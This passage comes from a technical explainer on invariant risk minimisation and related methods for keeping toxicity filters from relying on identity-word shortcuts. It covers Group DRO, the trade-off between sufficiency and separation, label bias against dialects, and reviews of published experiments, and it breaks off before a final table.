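minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f)

Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, and it makes losses equal only if that is the best way to do so. The outcome depends heavily on how the groups are defined. With the two forums as groups, the mention filter's highest loss is 0.509 and the wording filter's is 0.562, so Group DRO would choose the mention filter and keep the shortcut. The general reason, given by Arjovsky and colleagues, is that under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. Reweighting the two forums doesn't help when the mention is the better predictor on both.

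Sagawa and colleagues formed their groups differently, by combining the suspected shortcut with the label. Here that gives four groups, including one of harmless comments with a mention. The mention filter scores each of these comments 0.85, for a loss of about 1.90. The wording filter has a loss of 0.56 in every group, so Group DRO now selects it. This works because the developer has recorded which training comments mention the group, whereas IRM and V-REx need only the name of the forum.

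### What has to be true of the environments

IRM can detect a shortcut only if its strength varies between the training environments. If a mention agreed with the label 85% of the time on both forums, the mention filter would have zero gradients, so IRMv1 would not select the wording filter over it. Grunenwald and colleagues also observe that IRM falls back to ERM when there is no gap between environments. Small gaps are a problem too, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the gap. With agreement rates of 84% and 86%, the wording filter would have the lower IRMv1 loss only if λ were above about 460, instead of 18.6.

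The easiest way to make environments, splitting one forum's comments at random, therefore fails because both halves have the same correlations apart from chance differences. Splitting by some other property of the comments can produce real differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may also create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM is supposed to find. If people on every available forum abuse a minority to the same extent, a mention of that minority is a stable cue, and IRM will keep it because the method does not distinguish demographic or unfair cues from other stable ones.

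IRM also assumes that the real signal is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose hostile wording agreed with the label 70% of the time on forum 1 and 80% on forum 2, perhaps because insults between friends are common on forum 1. The wording filter would then also have a penalty, of about 0.0060 × λ, and would beat the mention filter only above a λ of about 31. Above about 43, both would lose to a filter that scores every comment 0.5, which is perfectly invariant but useless. A large λ can therefore remove the real signal along with the shortcut.

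A stable cue can look unstable when forums differ in how much abuse they contain. Suppose hostile wording appears in 75% of harmful comments and 25% of harmless ones on every forum. If half of a forum's comments are harmful, 75% of those with hostile wording are harmful, but if only 10% are harmful, the figure drops to 25%. No single score for hostile wording fits both forums, even though it is equally common among harmful comments on each, and equally common among harmless ones. Grunenwald and colleagues describe this as a structural difficulty for tasks in which the label comes first and shapes the text, and they kept the classes balanced in their experiments.

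Toxicity labels may fit the opposite description, since raters read a finished comment and then judge it. If raters everywhere apply the same standard, the same text has the same chance of a "harmful" label on every forum, however much abuse each forum contains. The full text then satisfies IRM's condition, so IRM provides no reason to discard any part of it. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding in such cases, at least with enough data and a large enough model. IRM is most useful when the data or model falls short, for instance when the training data contains too few harmless examples of a word for the model to learn from context.

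## What kind of fairness does invariance give?

IRM requires that comments with the same representation have the same chance of being harmful in every environment. If the environments are social groups, this is a fairness criterion called sufficiency. Sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the filter wrongly flags harmless comments equally often in each group. Equal error rates are a separate criterion, called separation, and a filter can rarely satisfy both.

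### Sufficiency and separation

For two groups, A and B, with S as the filter's score and y = 1 for a harmful text, the criteria are:

sufficiency: P(y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s

separation: P(flag | y = 0, A) = P(flag | y = 0, B) and P(flag | y = 1, A) = P(flag | y = 1, B)

Under sufficiency, a score of 0.8 means the same chance of harm in both groups. Under separation, a harmless text has the same chance of a false flag in both groups, and a harmful text has the same chance of getting through.

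Creager and colleagues matched training methods to the fairness criteria they resemble. The table gives three of the pairs.

| Method | What it makes equal across environments | Criterion if the environments are groups |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Chance of harm for a given description | Sufficiency |
| V-REx | Average loss | Equal loss |
| Predictive group invariance | Average prediction among texts with the same label | Separation |

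There is also a theoretical result that ERM tends to produce sufficiency without any fairness constraint. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the result suggests that IRM may add little if sufficiency across groups is the only goal.

Suppose that a filter gives every text a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and flags those with 0.8. Both scores are correct in both groups, so 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are harmful, and 20% of those that score 0.2. Half of group A's texts score 0.8, but only a fifth of group B's do. With 1,000 texts per group, the results are:

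| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Harmless, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Harmful, missed | 100 | 160 |
| Harmless, passed | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of harmful texts missed | 20% | 50% |

Sufficiency holds exactly, yet the filter flags harmless texts in group A more than three times as often as those in group B. It also misses half of the harmful texts in group B. If the texts are grouped by the people they mention, people in group B therefore get less protection from abuse.

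### Why the criteria clash

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings were compatible. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, a rating that implies about the same chance of reoffending for both groups must have unequal error rates.

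Her proof uses an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. For a safety filter, p is the share of a group's texts that are harmful (the base rate), and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − share of harmful texts missed)

In the example above, precision is 80% in both groups. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9% for group B. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates and miss rates cannot both be equal, except in extreme cases such as a filter with no false positives.

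Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Each score equals the true chance of harm in each group.
- Harmless texts have the same average score in each group.
- Harmful texts have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold at once only if the filter predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

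Equal base rates make it possible for calibrated scores to give equal error rates, but don't ensure it. Suppose half the standard English texts and half the texts in a dialect are harmful. The filter scores standard English texts 0.8 or 0.2, equally often, but it cannot tell harmful dialect texts from harmless ones and scores them all 0.5. In both groups, each score equals the proportion of texts with that score that are harmful. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter flags 20% of the harmless standard English texts and none of the dialect texts. With a threshold of 0.4, it flags every harmless dialect text and still 20% of the harmless standard English texts.

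Base rates differ a lot between the groups in CivilComments. By Chouldechova's equation, a filter with equal precision and equal miss rates would have a false positive rate 4.4 times as high for comments about Black people as for those about Christians. In the *WILDS* results described earlier, the rate was about 3.8 times as high. Precision works out at roughly 57% for comments about Black people and 49% for comments about Christians, so flags on comments about Christians were wrong slightly more often. The gap in false positive rates is therefore about what one would expect from a filter with nearly equal precision. This doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a filter can satisfy sufficiency while treating a mention of a group as evidence of harm, if it gives the mention exactly the weight the data supports.

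The choice of criterion depends on what happens to flagged texts. Chouldechova showed that if everyone above a threshold gets a harsher penalty, innocent members of the group with the higher false positive rate are penalised more on average, by an amount proportional to the gap in false positive rates. If a website suspended the writer of every flagged text for ten days, people who wrote harmless texts in the worked example would be suspended for an average of 2 days in group A and 0.6 days in group B. Sufficiency is more useful to a moderator who reads the flagged texts. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, if a score means different things in different groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. But separation is the relevant criterion for the complaint that a filter blocks harmless text from some groups more often.

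### Forums as environments

If the environments are forums, IRM aims at sufficiency between forums, so that a given score means the same probability of harm on each. The effect on social groups depends on the data. In the two-forum example, IRM selects the wording filter, which flags 25% of harmless comments whether or not they mention the group. The filter therefore satisfies separation between comments that mention the group and those that don't, but it violates sufficiency. On forum 1, all comments with hostile wording score 0.75, although 92% of those that mention the group are harmful, compared with 43% of those that don't.

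By contrast, the ERM filter that combines both cues gives correct scores on the pooled data for comments with and without a mention, but it flags every harmless comment with a mention and no harmless comment without one. IRM produced separation between the social groups here, although its own condition is sufficiency between forums. It doesn't guarantee this in general. It worked here because the mention was the unstable cue and was independent of the wording among comments with the same label.

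Adragna and colleagues used environments of this type in their toxicity experiments. Half the comments in each environment mentioned the group, and the environments differed only in how strongly mentions were linked to toxicity. They could then measure fairness by the gap in error rates between comments that mentioned the group and comments that didn't.

IRM can leave the shortcut in place if the groups themselves are the environments. Suppose one environment contains all the comments that mention a demographic group and the other contains the rest. IRM compares only descriptions that occur in both environments. If the representation records whether a comment mentions a group, no description occurs in both, so the invariance condition holds automatically, even for a filter that uses the shortcut.

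### Training for separation directly

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, introduced a penalty that compares only examples with the same label. They first divide the training data into examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails, using an early version of Creager and colleagues' method. The objective, called predictive group invariance, is:

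minimise: average loss + λ · Σ_c KL(average prediction on Q_c, average prediction on P_c)

Here c is a label, P_c contains the examples with that label where the shortcut works, and Q_c contains those where it fails. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a filter that treats mentions as evidence of harm, the shortcut works on harmless comments without a mention and fails on harmless comments with one. If the examples are divided correctly, the penalty therefore pushes the average scores of these two sets together, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' second condition.

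Equal average scores don't guarantee equal false positive rates. If every harmless comment that mentions a demographic group scores 0.3, while half of the other harmless comments score 0 and half score 0.6, both averages are 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags none of the harmless comments that mention a group and half of the others.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the penalty on images, not text. In a test with coloured digits, they gave the test digits colours that had gone with other digits in training. Accuracy was 39% with ERM, 55% with IRMv1 and 98% with predictive group invariance. On a harder set, with objects pasted onto photographs of places, accuracy was 29%, 29% and 36%. Accuracy on images like the training data fell from 81% with ERM to 75% with predictive group invariance. The large gain on digits is therefore weak evidence that the penalty would help with a task as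 complicated as judging comments.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, began with a requirement on individual texts. A filter f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute, such as the group mentioned, if:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the attribute

X(z) is the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value z and all else had stayed fixed. The swap test by Hartmann and colleagues is a rough check of counterfactual invariance. Developers usually have only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out statistical conditions that any counterfactually invariant filter must meet. Developers can check these conditions on ordinary data, but only with group labels or a proxy for them.

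The right condition depends on how the data arose. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the analysis to further cases. The table combines results from the two papers. Its last three rows assume that the group has no real bearing on whether a text is harmful.

| How the data arose | Condition |
|---|---|
| The label came first and shaped the text | Separation |
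| The text came first, and a common cause links group and label | Demographic parity (equal shares flagged) |
| The text came first, and its group and label affected whether it entered the data | Separation |
| The text came first, and its group and other features affected whether it entered the data | Sufficiency |
| Raters make different errors for different groups | Demographic parity |

If a developer asks people or a language model to write harmful prompts, the label comes first, so separation is appropriate. If raters judge existing comments, the text comes first, and the developer has to know why mentions and harm are correlated. They could have a common cause, such as a news story that attracts both mentions of a minority and abuse. If the dataset consists of comments that users reported, selection may have produced the correlation. A training set that mixes these sources may have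 no single appropriate fairness condition.

Choosing the wrong fairness criterion can make a model more sensitive to the attribute it should ignore. Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT on Amazon reviews, with penalties for violating either separation or demographic parity. In one test, the label was a product category, which comes before the review and shapes it, and the attribute was the reviewer's sentiment. The demographic parity penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than using no penalty. In another test, where the label also came first, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry irrelevant information. Changing these words flipped 1.4% of predictions with the separation penalty and at least 2.8% with the demographic parity penalty. The demographic parity penalty also reduced accuracy.

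*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) shows that when the label causes the input features, a classifier that satisfies separation also keeps the same average loss as the strength of the shortcut changes. Conversely, methods that successfully keep the loss stable produce classifiers that approximately satisfy separation.

Full invariance to mentions of demographic groups can go too far, because some statements are hateful only if they are about people. A filter that ignored whether the subject is a demographic group would have to score OpenAI's template sentences about groups and about blankets the same. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual invariance excludes such information even when it is useful everywhere. For a hate filter, invariance to which group a sentence mentions is a more sensible aim than invariance to whether it mentions one.

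Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues raise a similar concern about IRM in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (2021). Members of an ethnic community may use language on their own forums that means something different elsewhere, and a hate-speech filter may need those local cues. They propose applying IRM only within clusters of similar environments. They tested this on simulated numbers, not text, and measured fairness by the variance of error across environments, which is closer to the aim of V-REx than to sufficiency.

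### When the labels are biased

All these criteria treat the labels as correct. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other.

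Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. In the first collection, the classifier marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The pattern wasn't only a product of the dialect estimates, because it also appeared in a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race. In that set, the average predicted probability of offensiveness was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white ones.

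The correlations could reflect differences in the tweets' content rather than errors in the labels. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking new crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Workers said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone when the instructions gave no information about dialect, but only 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect and asked them to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.44. At least some of the original severity therefore came from how raters read the dialect.

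If raters everywhere share this bias, the dialect is a stable cue and IRM keeps it. Suppose that in the two-forum example, biased raters label comments so that the mention (or a dialect feature) agrees with the label 85% of the time on both forums. IRMv1 then selects the same two-cue filter as ERM at any λ. A comment with the biased cue but no hostile wording scores 0.65 and gets flagged, whereas in the original example a large λ reduced its score to 0.25. V-REx doesn't help either, because the losses on the two forums are equal.

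The two Twitter collections suggest this worry is realistic. Their compilers gathered the tweets in different ways, but the dialect's correlation with the harmful label was similar in both, so IRM would have little to detect. Adragna and colleagues also warn that biased toxicity labels may change which relations are stable, making it harder for IRM to find the intended one.

Separation also fails when measured with biased labels. Suppose raters wrongly mark 40 of 100 harmless dialect texts as harmful, and a filter copies their judgements exactly. Its measured false positive rate is zero because those 40 texts count as harmful, but its true rate is 40%. For the same reason, the 46.3% that Sap and colleagues measured may be too low.

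Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels. It counts correct flags as well as false ones, which was the earlier objection to it, but when labels are biased nobody knows which flags are correct. Anthis and Veitch recommend it for such data if the group affects only the errors in the labels and not the true rate of harm. That assumption may be reasonable for a dialect, but it is less plausible for mentions of a minority that people often abuse.

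### Can different raters expose the bias?

One could reply that developers should choose environments with different raters or guidelines. If one set of raters judges a dialect more harshly than another, the dialect is no longer a stable cue, giving IRM a difference to detect. Sap and colleagues' experiment shows that instructions can create such a difference. They didn't train an invariant classifier on the resulting labels, but one can work out what IRM would do in a simple case.

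Suppose that two sets of raters label the same texts. Half the texts are in a dialect, and half are truly harmful whether or not they are in the dialect. Hostile wording matches true harm 75% of the time. Both sets of raters label every text correctly, except that the first set marks 50% of harmless dialect texts as harmful and the second marks 30%.

Strictly, no representation can satisfy IRM's condition here, not even one that describes all texts identically. Both environments contain the same texts, so each description occurs equally often in both. If each description also had the same share of harmful labels in both, the overall share would be equal too, but it is 62.5% in one and 57.5% in the other.

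IRMv1 enforces only part of the full condition, so it still produces a filter. The table shows the scores for dialect texts. Standard English texts score 0.75 with hostile wording and 0.25 without it for every row.

| Training | Dialect, hostile wording | Dialect, no hostile wording |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on both sets of labels | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ERM on the second set only | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.80 | 0.39 |
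| ERM on correct labels | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, ERM on all the labels flags every dialect text, while IRMv1 flags only those with hostile wording. The reply is therefore partly right. IRMv1 also does better than training on the less biased labels alone. But a dialect text without hostile wording still scores 0.39, compared with 0.25 for a similar text in standard English. In this example, IRMv1 gives 0.39 for any two unequal error rates. If the second set of raters made no errors, ERM on their labels would give the correct 0.25, and IRMv1 would do worse.

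IRM thus makes most sense when raters disagree and the developer doesn't know whom to trust. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, it is unclear which raters to trust. The workers who were shown the dialect may have been more accurate, but according to the paper they may also have been trying not to seem prejudiced. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, so the study gives little evidence of how speakers of the dialect would have rated the tweets.

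This approach also has practical drawbacks. To tell raters about a text's dialect, a developer has to estimate the missing group label. Grouping the ratings by rater avoids this but requires information about the raters. Some sets of raters may also be stricter than others with all texts. The link between hostile wording and the ratings would then vary between sets, and IRM may make the filter rely less on that wording as well as on dialect.

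## Does it work when the environments are known?

In controlled experiments on text, IRM weakens a strong shortcut and improves accuracy when the shortcut reverses. But the gain on toxic comments was modest, and the classifier may have learned to rely partly on comment length. Results have varied widely with shortcuts that occur naturally in a dataset. IRM gained about 35 percentage points on biographies in which gender was linked to profession, but less than 3 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Theoretical work suggests reasons for the weak results: real text contains many shortcuts, the available environments may be few or similar, and IRMv1 can accept a filter that isn't invariant.

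### The first test on toxic comments

Adragna and colleagues used the identity labels in CivilComments to build separate sets of environments for Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people and neurodiverse people (a category covering mental illness and intellectual or learning disabilities). In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. Mention of the group matched the toxicity label in 80% of comments in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. These are the same rates as in the two-forum example above.

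The researchers used Sentence-BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each comment into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then trained a logistic regression on the embeddings, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. They chose a simple classifier because they expected it to learn a strong shortcut more readily than a large model would, leaving IRM more to correct.

The table shows averages over ten runs. The equalised-odds gap compares comments in the test environment that mention the group with those that don't. It is the average of the difference in their false positive rates and the difference in their miss rates.

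| Group | Accuracy, as in training: ERM | IRM | Accuracy, shortcut reversed: ERM | IRM | Equalised-odds gap: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

For three of the groups, IRM was clearly more accurate under reversal and had a much smaller gap. But random guessing would get 50% on this test, so 58.1% is a poor result for a filter. Adragna and his co-authors estimated the best achievable accuracy at 80.3% by training a similar classifier on comments that mention no identity.

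The accuracies and gaps also imply where the errors fell. For the Black group, the shortcut gives the wrong answer when a comment about Black people is harmless or a comment about something else is toxic. On average, ERM was wrong about 57% of the time in these two cases and IRM about 45%. In the two cases where the shortcut gives the right answer, ERM was wrong about 7% of the time and IRM about 15%. If mentions had no relation to toxicity, all four cases would be equally common, and accuracy would be about 68% with ERM and 70% with IRM. Most of the ten-point gain in accuracy therefore comes from testing on a forum where the shortcut reverses. IRM's smaller gap in error rates doesn't depend on how common each case is, so it is the more useful result for fairness.

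The paper also reports smaller demographic parity gaps for three of the four groups, but that measure is uninformative here because even a filter that made no errors would have a gap of 80 points in the test environment.

To check that IRM's advantage came from ignoring mentions, the researchers gave both classifiers an extra input indicating whether the comment mentioned the group. Under reversal, ERM's accuracy fell by 12 points on average and IRM's by about 3. IRM now also did better for the neurodiverse group, with 56.8% against ERM's 47.0%. The original embeddings may have contained too little information about mentions of this group for ERM to exploit, which would explain why IRM had not helped there before.

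### What the classifier used instead

Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM was using comment length as its stable cue. To test this, they represented each comment as either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but the sum usually grows with the number of words, whereas the average doesn't. They kept the extra input for mentions.

| Representation | As in training: ERM | IRM | Shortcut reversed: ERM | IRM |
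|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

Without information about length, IRM did no better than chance, even under the training conditions. ERM relied almost entirely on the mention. The paper concludes that length was the best candidate for the stable cue.

This is plausible but not certain. An average of word vectors still reflects which words a comment contains, including insults, so it is surprising that IRM learned nothing useful from it. Averages are also smaller than sums, and training penalised large weights, which makes small inputs harder to use, so the difference in scale may explain part of the result.

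If length was the cue, the filter became fairer across groups without becoming better at recognising abuse. It would probably do badly on a platform such as Twitter, where all posts are short. Length satisfied IRM's condition because its relation to toxicity was similar in the two training environments, which came from the same collection of news comments. Using environments from different platforms might have prevented the filter from relying on length.

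The experiment was easier for IRM than real use would be, in two ways. First, the researchers tried 50 random settings for each method and chose the one with the best combined accuracy on the training-like data and the reversed test data. A developer who doesn't yet have labelled comments from the new forum can't choose this way. Second, the researchers needed identity labels to build the environments. They suggest that subforums of a site like Reddit could serve as natural environments, but they didn't test this.

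### Three origins of a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments to test whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut arose. They tested three origins, which resemble cases from the fairness discussion above: the label may produce the cue, a hidden common cause may affect both, or the way texts are selected may link them.

The researchers simulated each origin in three collections of text. The tasks were to tell helpful Amazon book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their descriptions. For the first origin, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data. For the second, a hidden variable changed some of the labels and influenced which word they inserted.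 For the third, they only chose which texts to keep, for example so that most of the helpful reviews gave high star ratings.

The next table gives accuracy with the shortcut reversed, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
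| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine settings on data that differed from the training data, but worse in all nine, by between 2.2 and 11.7 points, on data like the training data. It did worse there because it gave up a cue that still works on such data. When the researchers varied how much the two training environments differed, even a small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and larger ones tended to help more.

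IRM's gains over ERM depend on how well the shortcut predicts the training labels compared with the real content. The researchers deliberately gave 20% of the training texts in the first row a wrong label, which made the real content less predictive. In their search for a good value of λ on news articles, ERM reached 80.7% under reversal with correct labels, and IRM reached 73.3% at λ = 100. With 20% wrong labels, ERM fell to 41.0% and IRM rose to 80.2%.

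In the same search, ERM beat IRM on shortcuts with a hidden common cause at all four values of λ, on all three collections and at every level of label noise, although the paper describes IRM as consistently better. The search averaged over more than one shortcut strength, so the shortcut may have been too weak to harm ERM much. IRM would then have lost accuracy for little benefit.

### Gender in biographies and names in film reviews

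The inserted words were artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. A classifier had to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physician from nurse. It didn't receive the person's gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns usually reveal it. This test therefore resembles a demographic shortcut in a safety filter more closely than the "moon" and "sun" experiment does.

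The researchers selected biographies so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. All the test biographies were of people with the less typical gender, such as male nurses and female physicians. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. For physicians and nurses, it rose from 35.0% to 83.6%. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, for which accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below chance.

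IRM helped more when the professions were similar. The average gain was 43.9 points for the five most similar pairs and 26.9 for the five least similar. The biographies of rappers and nurses, for example, differ so much that ERM can distinguish them with less reliance on gender. A safety filter would probably show the same pattern, relying on identity words most for subtle or ambiguous comments and least for open threats.

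Again, the conditions favoured a large effect. A quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, and λ was 1,000, ten times the value in the main experiments. In another run with six professions, ERM alone was still 70.6% accurate when the gender cue was reversed, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading cue.

Another experiment used actors' names, a cue that has some meaning of its own. The researchers replaced the names in 5% of film reviews so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The names matched the review's verdict every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The researchers then measured how far accuracy dropped when a test review contained the misleading name.

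| Training | Overall test accuracy | Average drop | Drop for negative reviews | Drop for positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRMv1, λ = 25 | 74.0% | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRMv1, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A larger λ reduced the average drop but, beyond a point, also lowered accuracy. The low average at λ = 100 is misleading because it combines a drop for one name with a gain for another. Morgan Freeman's name still made the classifier misclassify negative reviews, and more often than at λ = 75. Adam Sandler's name now raised accuracy on positive reviews instead of lowering it, so the classifier had begun to treat his name as a sign of a positive review.

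A pretrained language model already associates identity words with certain contexts, so they resemble these names more than they resemble "moon" and "sun". A developer who looks only at an average gap could miss a remaining rise in false flags if a change in missed abuse cancels it out. The best λ also depended on how often the names appeared. Accuracy was highest at λ = 10 when they appeared in 10% of reviews, and at λ = 25 and 50 when they appeared in 25%.

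In all these experiments, the researchers froze the language model, DistilBERT, and trained only one linear layer on top of it. This allows a clean comparison between ERM and IRM, but doesn't show what the penalty does when developers train the whole model. The researchers also chose their usual λ of 100 by its accuracy on reversed data, built every environment themselves, and didn't compare IRM with rival methods such as Group DRO.

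### Shortcuts that were already in the data

Earlier experiments came closer to ordinary conditions and had less encouraging results. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested the method on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. For example, a second sentence with a negation often contradicts the first, and sentences that share many words often agree.

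In a toy problem with made-up strings of letters, IRM ignored the shortcut completely and got 100% on the reversed test, while ERM got 0%. Next, the researchers put artificial marker words into real sentences and trained BERT in full. When the marker was always wrong, ERM still got 79.2% and IRM got 83.5%. A model trained without any markers got 88.9%.

Finally, they used the shortcuts already present in the data. The sentences didn't come with suitable environments, so the researchers trained a model that could see only the cue, such as the second sentence. They used its predictions to sort the examples by whether the cue suggested the right label, a wrong label or no label. Then they mixed these groups to create two artificial environments, one where the cue was right 70% of the time and one where it was right 90% of the time.

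On examples where the second sentence was misleading, accuracy was 62.6% with ERM and 65.1% with IRM, a difference about as large as the variation between IRM runs with different random seeds. IRM lost six points where the second sentence pointed to the right label, and almost two where it was uninformative. For word overlap, IRM gained 1.5 points on misleading examples, again within the variation between runs. It also reduced the overlap shortcut for one label but slightly strengthened it for the other, much as it treated the two actors' names differently. On two separate test sets designed to expose shortcuts, IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

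Dranker and colleagues then varied the amount of data, the share of examples that contained the cue, and the cue's strength. IRM tended to do better only when the training set was large and the cue was both common and strong. With less data, some runs predicted little better than chance, even on the training examples. The small gain may also partly reflect the difficulty of the test, because human raters had agreed less on the misleading examples.

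In the *WILDS* benchmarks from 2020, IRM reached 66.3% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, compared with 56.0% for ERM. A much simpler correction did better. Most of the comments are harmless, and balancing toxic and harmless comments in training gave 69.2% without an invariance penalty.

The CivilComments result is also a poor test of IRM. *WILDS* formed the environments by combining the toxicity label with whether a comment mentions Black people, so each environment contained only toxic or only harmless comments. If a description occurs in both kinds of environment, the comments that fit it are always toxic in one and never toxic in the other. A filter can therefore satisfy IRM's condition on this data only if it separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM also had no consistent advantage over ERM across the other *WILDS* datasets, where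 environments are natural units such as hospitals or reviewers.

### More shortcuts than environments

One explanation for the weak results is that real text contains many shortcuts at once. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which a text has stable features and shortcut features. Each feature varies around an average that depends on the label. This average is the same in every environment for stable features but differs between environments for shortcut features. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed unlimited data and known environments, so any failure must come from the method itself.

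Their main result for linear models is that, apart from unusual special cases, the best solution to IRM's problem uses only the stable features if there are more environments than shortcut features. If there are fewer environments, or an equal number, the best solution uses some of the shortcuts and has a lower training loss than the filter that IRM is supposed to find.

For example, suppose that mentions of a minority and a certain kind of slang are both linked to abuse. On forum 1, harmful comments score 2 points higher than harmless ones on mentions and 1 point higher on slang. On forum 2, the differences are 1 point for mentions and 2 for slang. Each cue is unstable, and IRM could detect that. But the sum of the two scores is 3 points higher for harmful comments on both forums. If the scores vary by the same amount everywhere, this sum is an equally good cue on both forums, so IRM has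 no basis for rejecting it. On a forum where neither cue is linked to abuse, a filter that relies on the sum will flag harmless comments.

A third forum with differences of 2 and 2 would show that the sum is not constant, because it would be 4 points instead of 3. Each suitable new environment rules out another such combination. With hundreds of shortcut features, a developer might need hundreds of environments. Dialect is a difficult case because it consists of many features of spelling, grammar and vocabulary. The experiments described above mostly had two environments and one main shortcut.

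For non-linear models, which include neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a filter that ignores the shortcuts on almost all texts like those in training but uses them on unfamiliar ones. IRMv1's penalty for this filter is tiny, because texts on which it uses the shortcuts are so rare in the training data. On a forum sufficiently unlike the training forums, it behaves like an ERM filter, and if the shortcuts are strongly reversed there, it is wrong about nearly every text. Extra environments solve this problem only if they cover nearly the whole range of conditions the filter will meet.

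This proves that such a filter exists and incurs almost no penalty, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction only works if the environments barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorise them. Comments from several English-language news sites may overlap far more.

### When IRMv1 accepts the wrong filter

Kamath and colleagues found a simple case in which IRMv1's check of the filter's overall confidence goes wrong. In the two-forum version of this case, hostile wording agrees with the label 90% of the time on both forums, and a mention agrees 80% of the time on one and 75% on the other. The stable cue is stronger than the shortcut here, but it was weaker in the earlier example.

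They again used squared error. Converted into scores between 0 and 1, the resulting filters are as follows.

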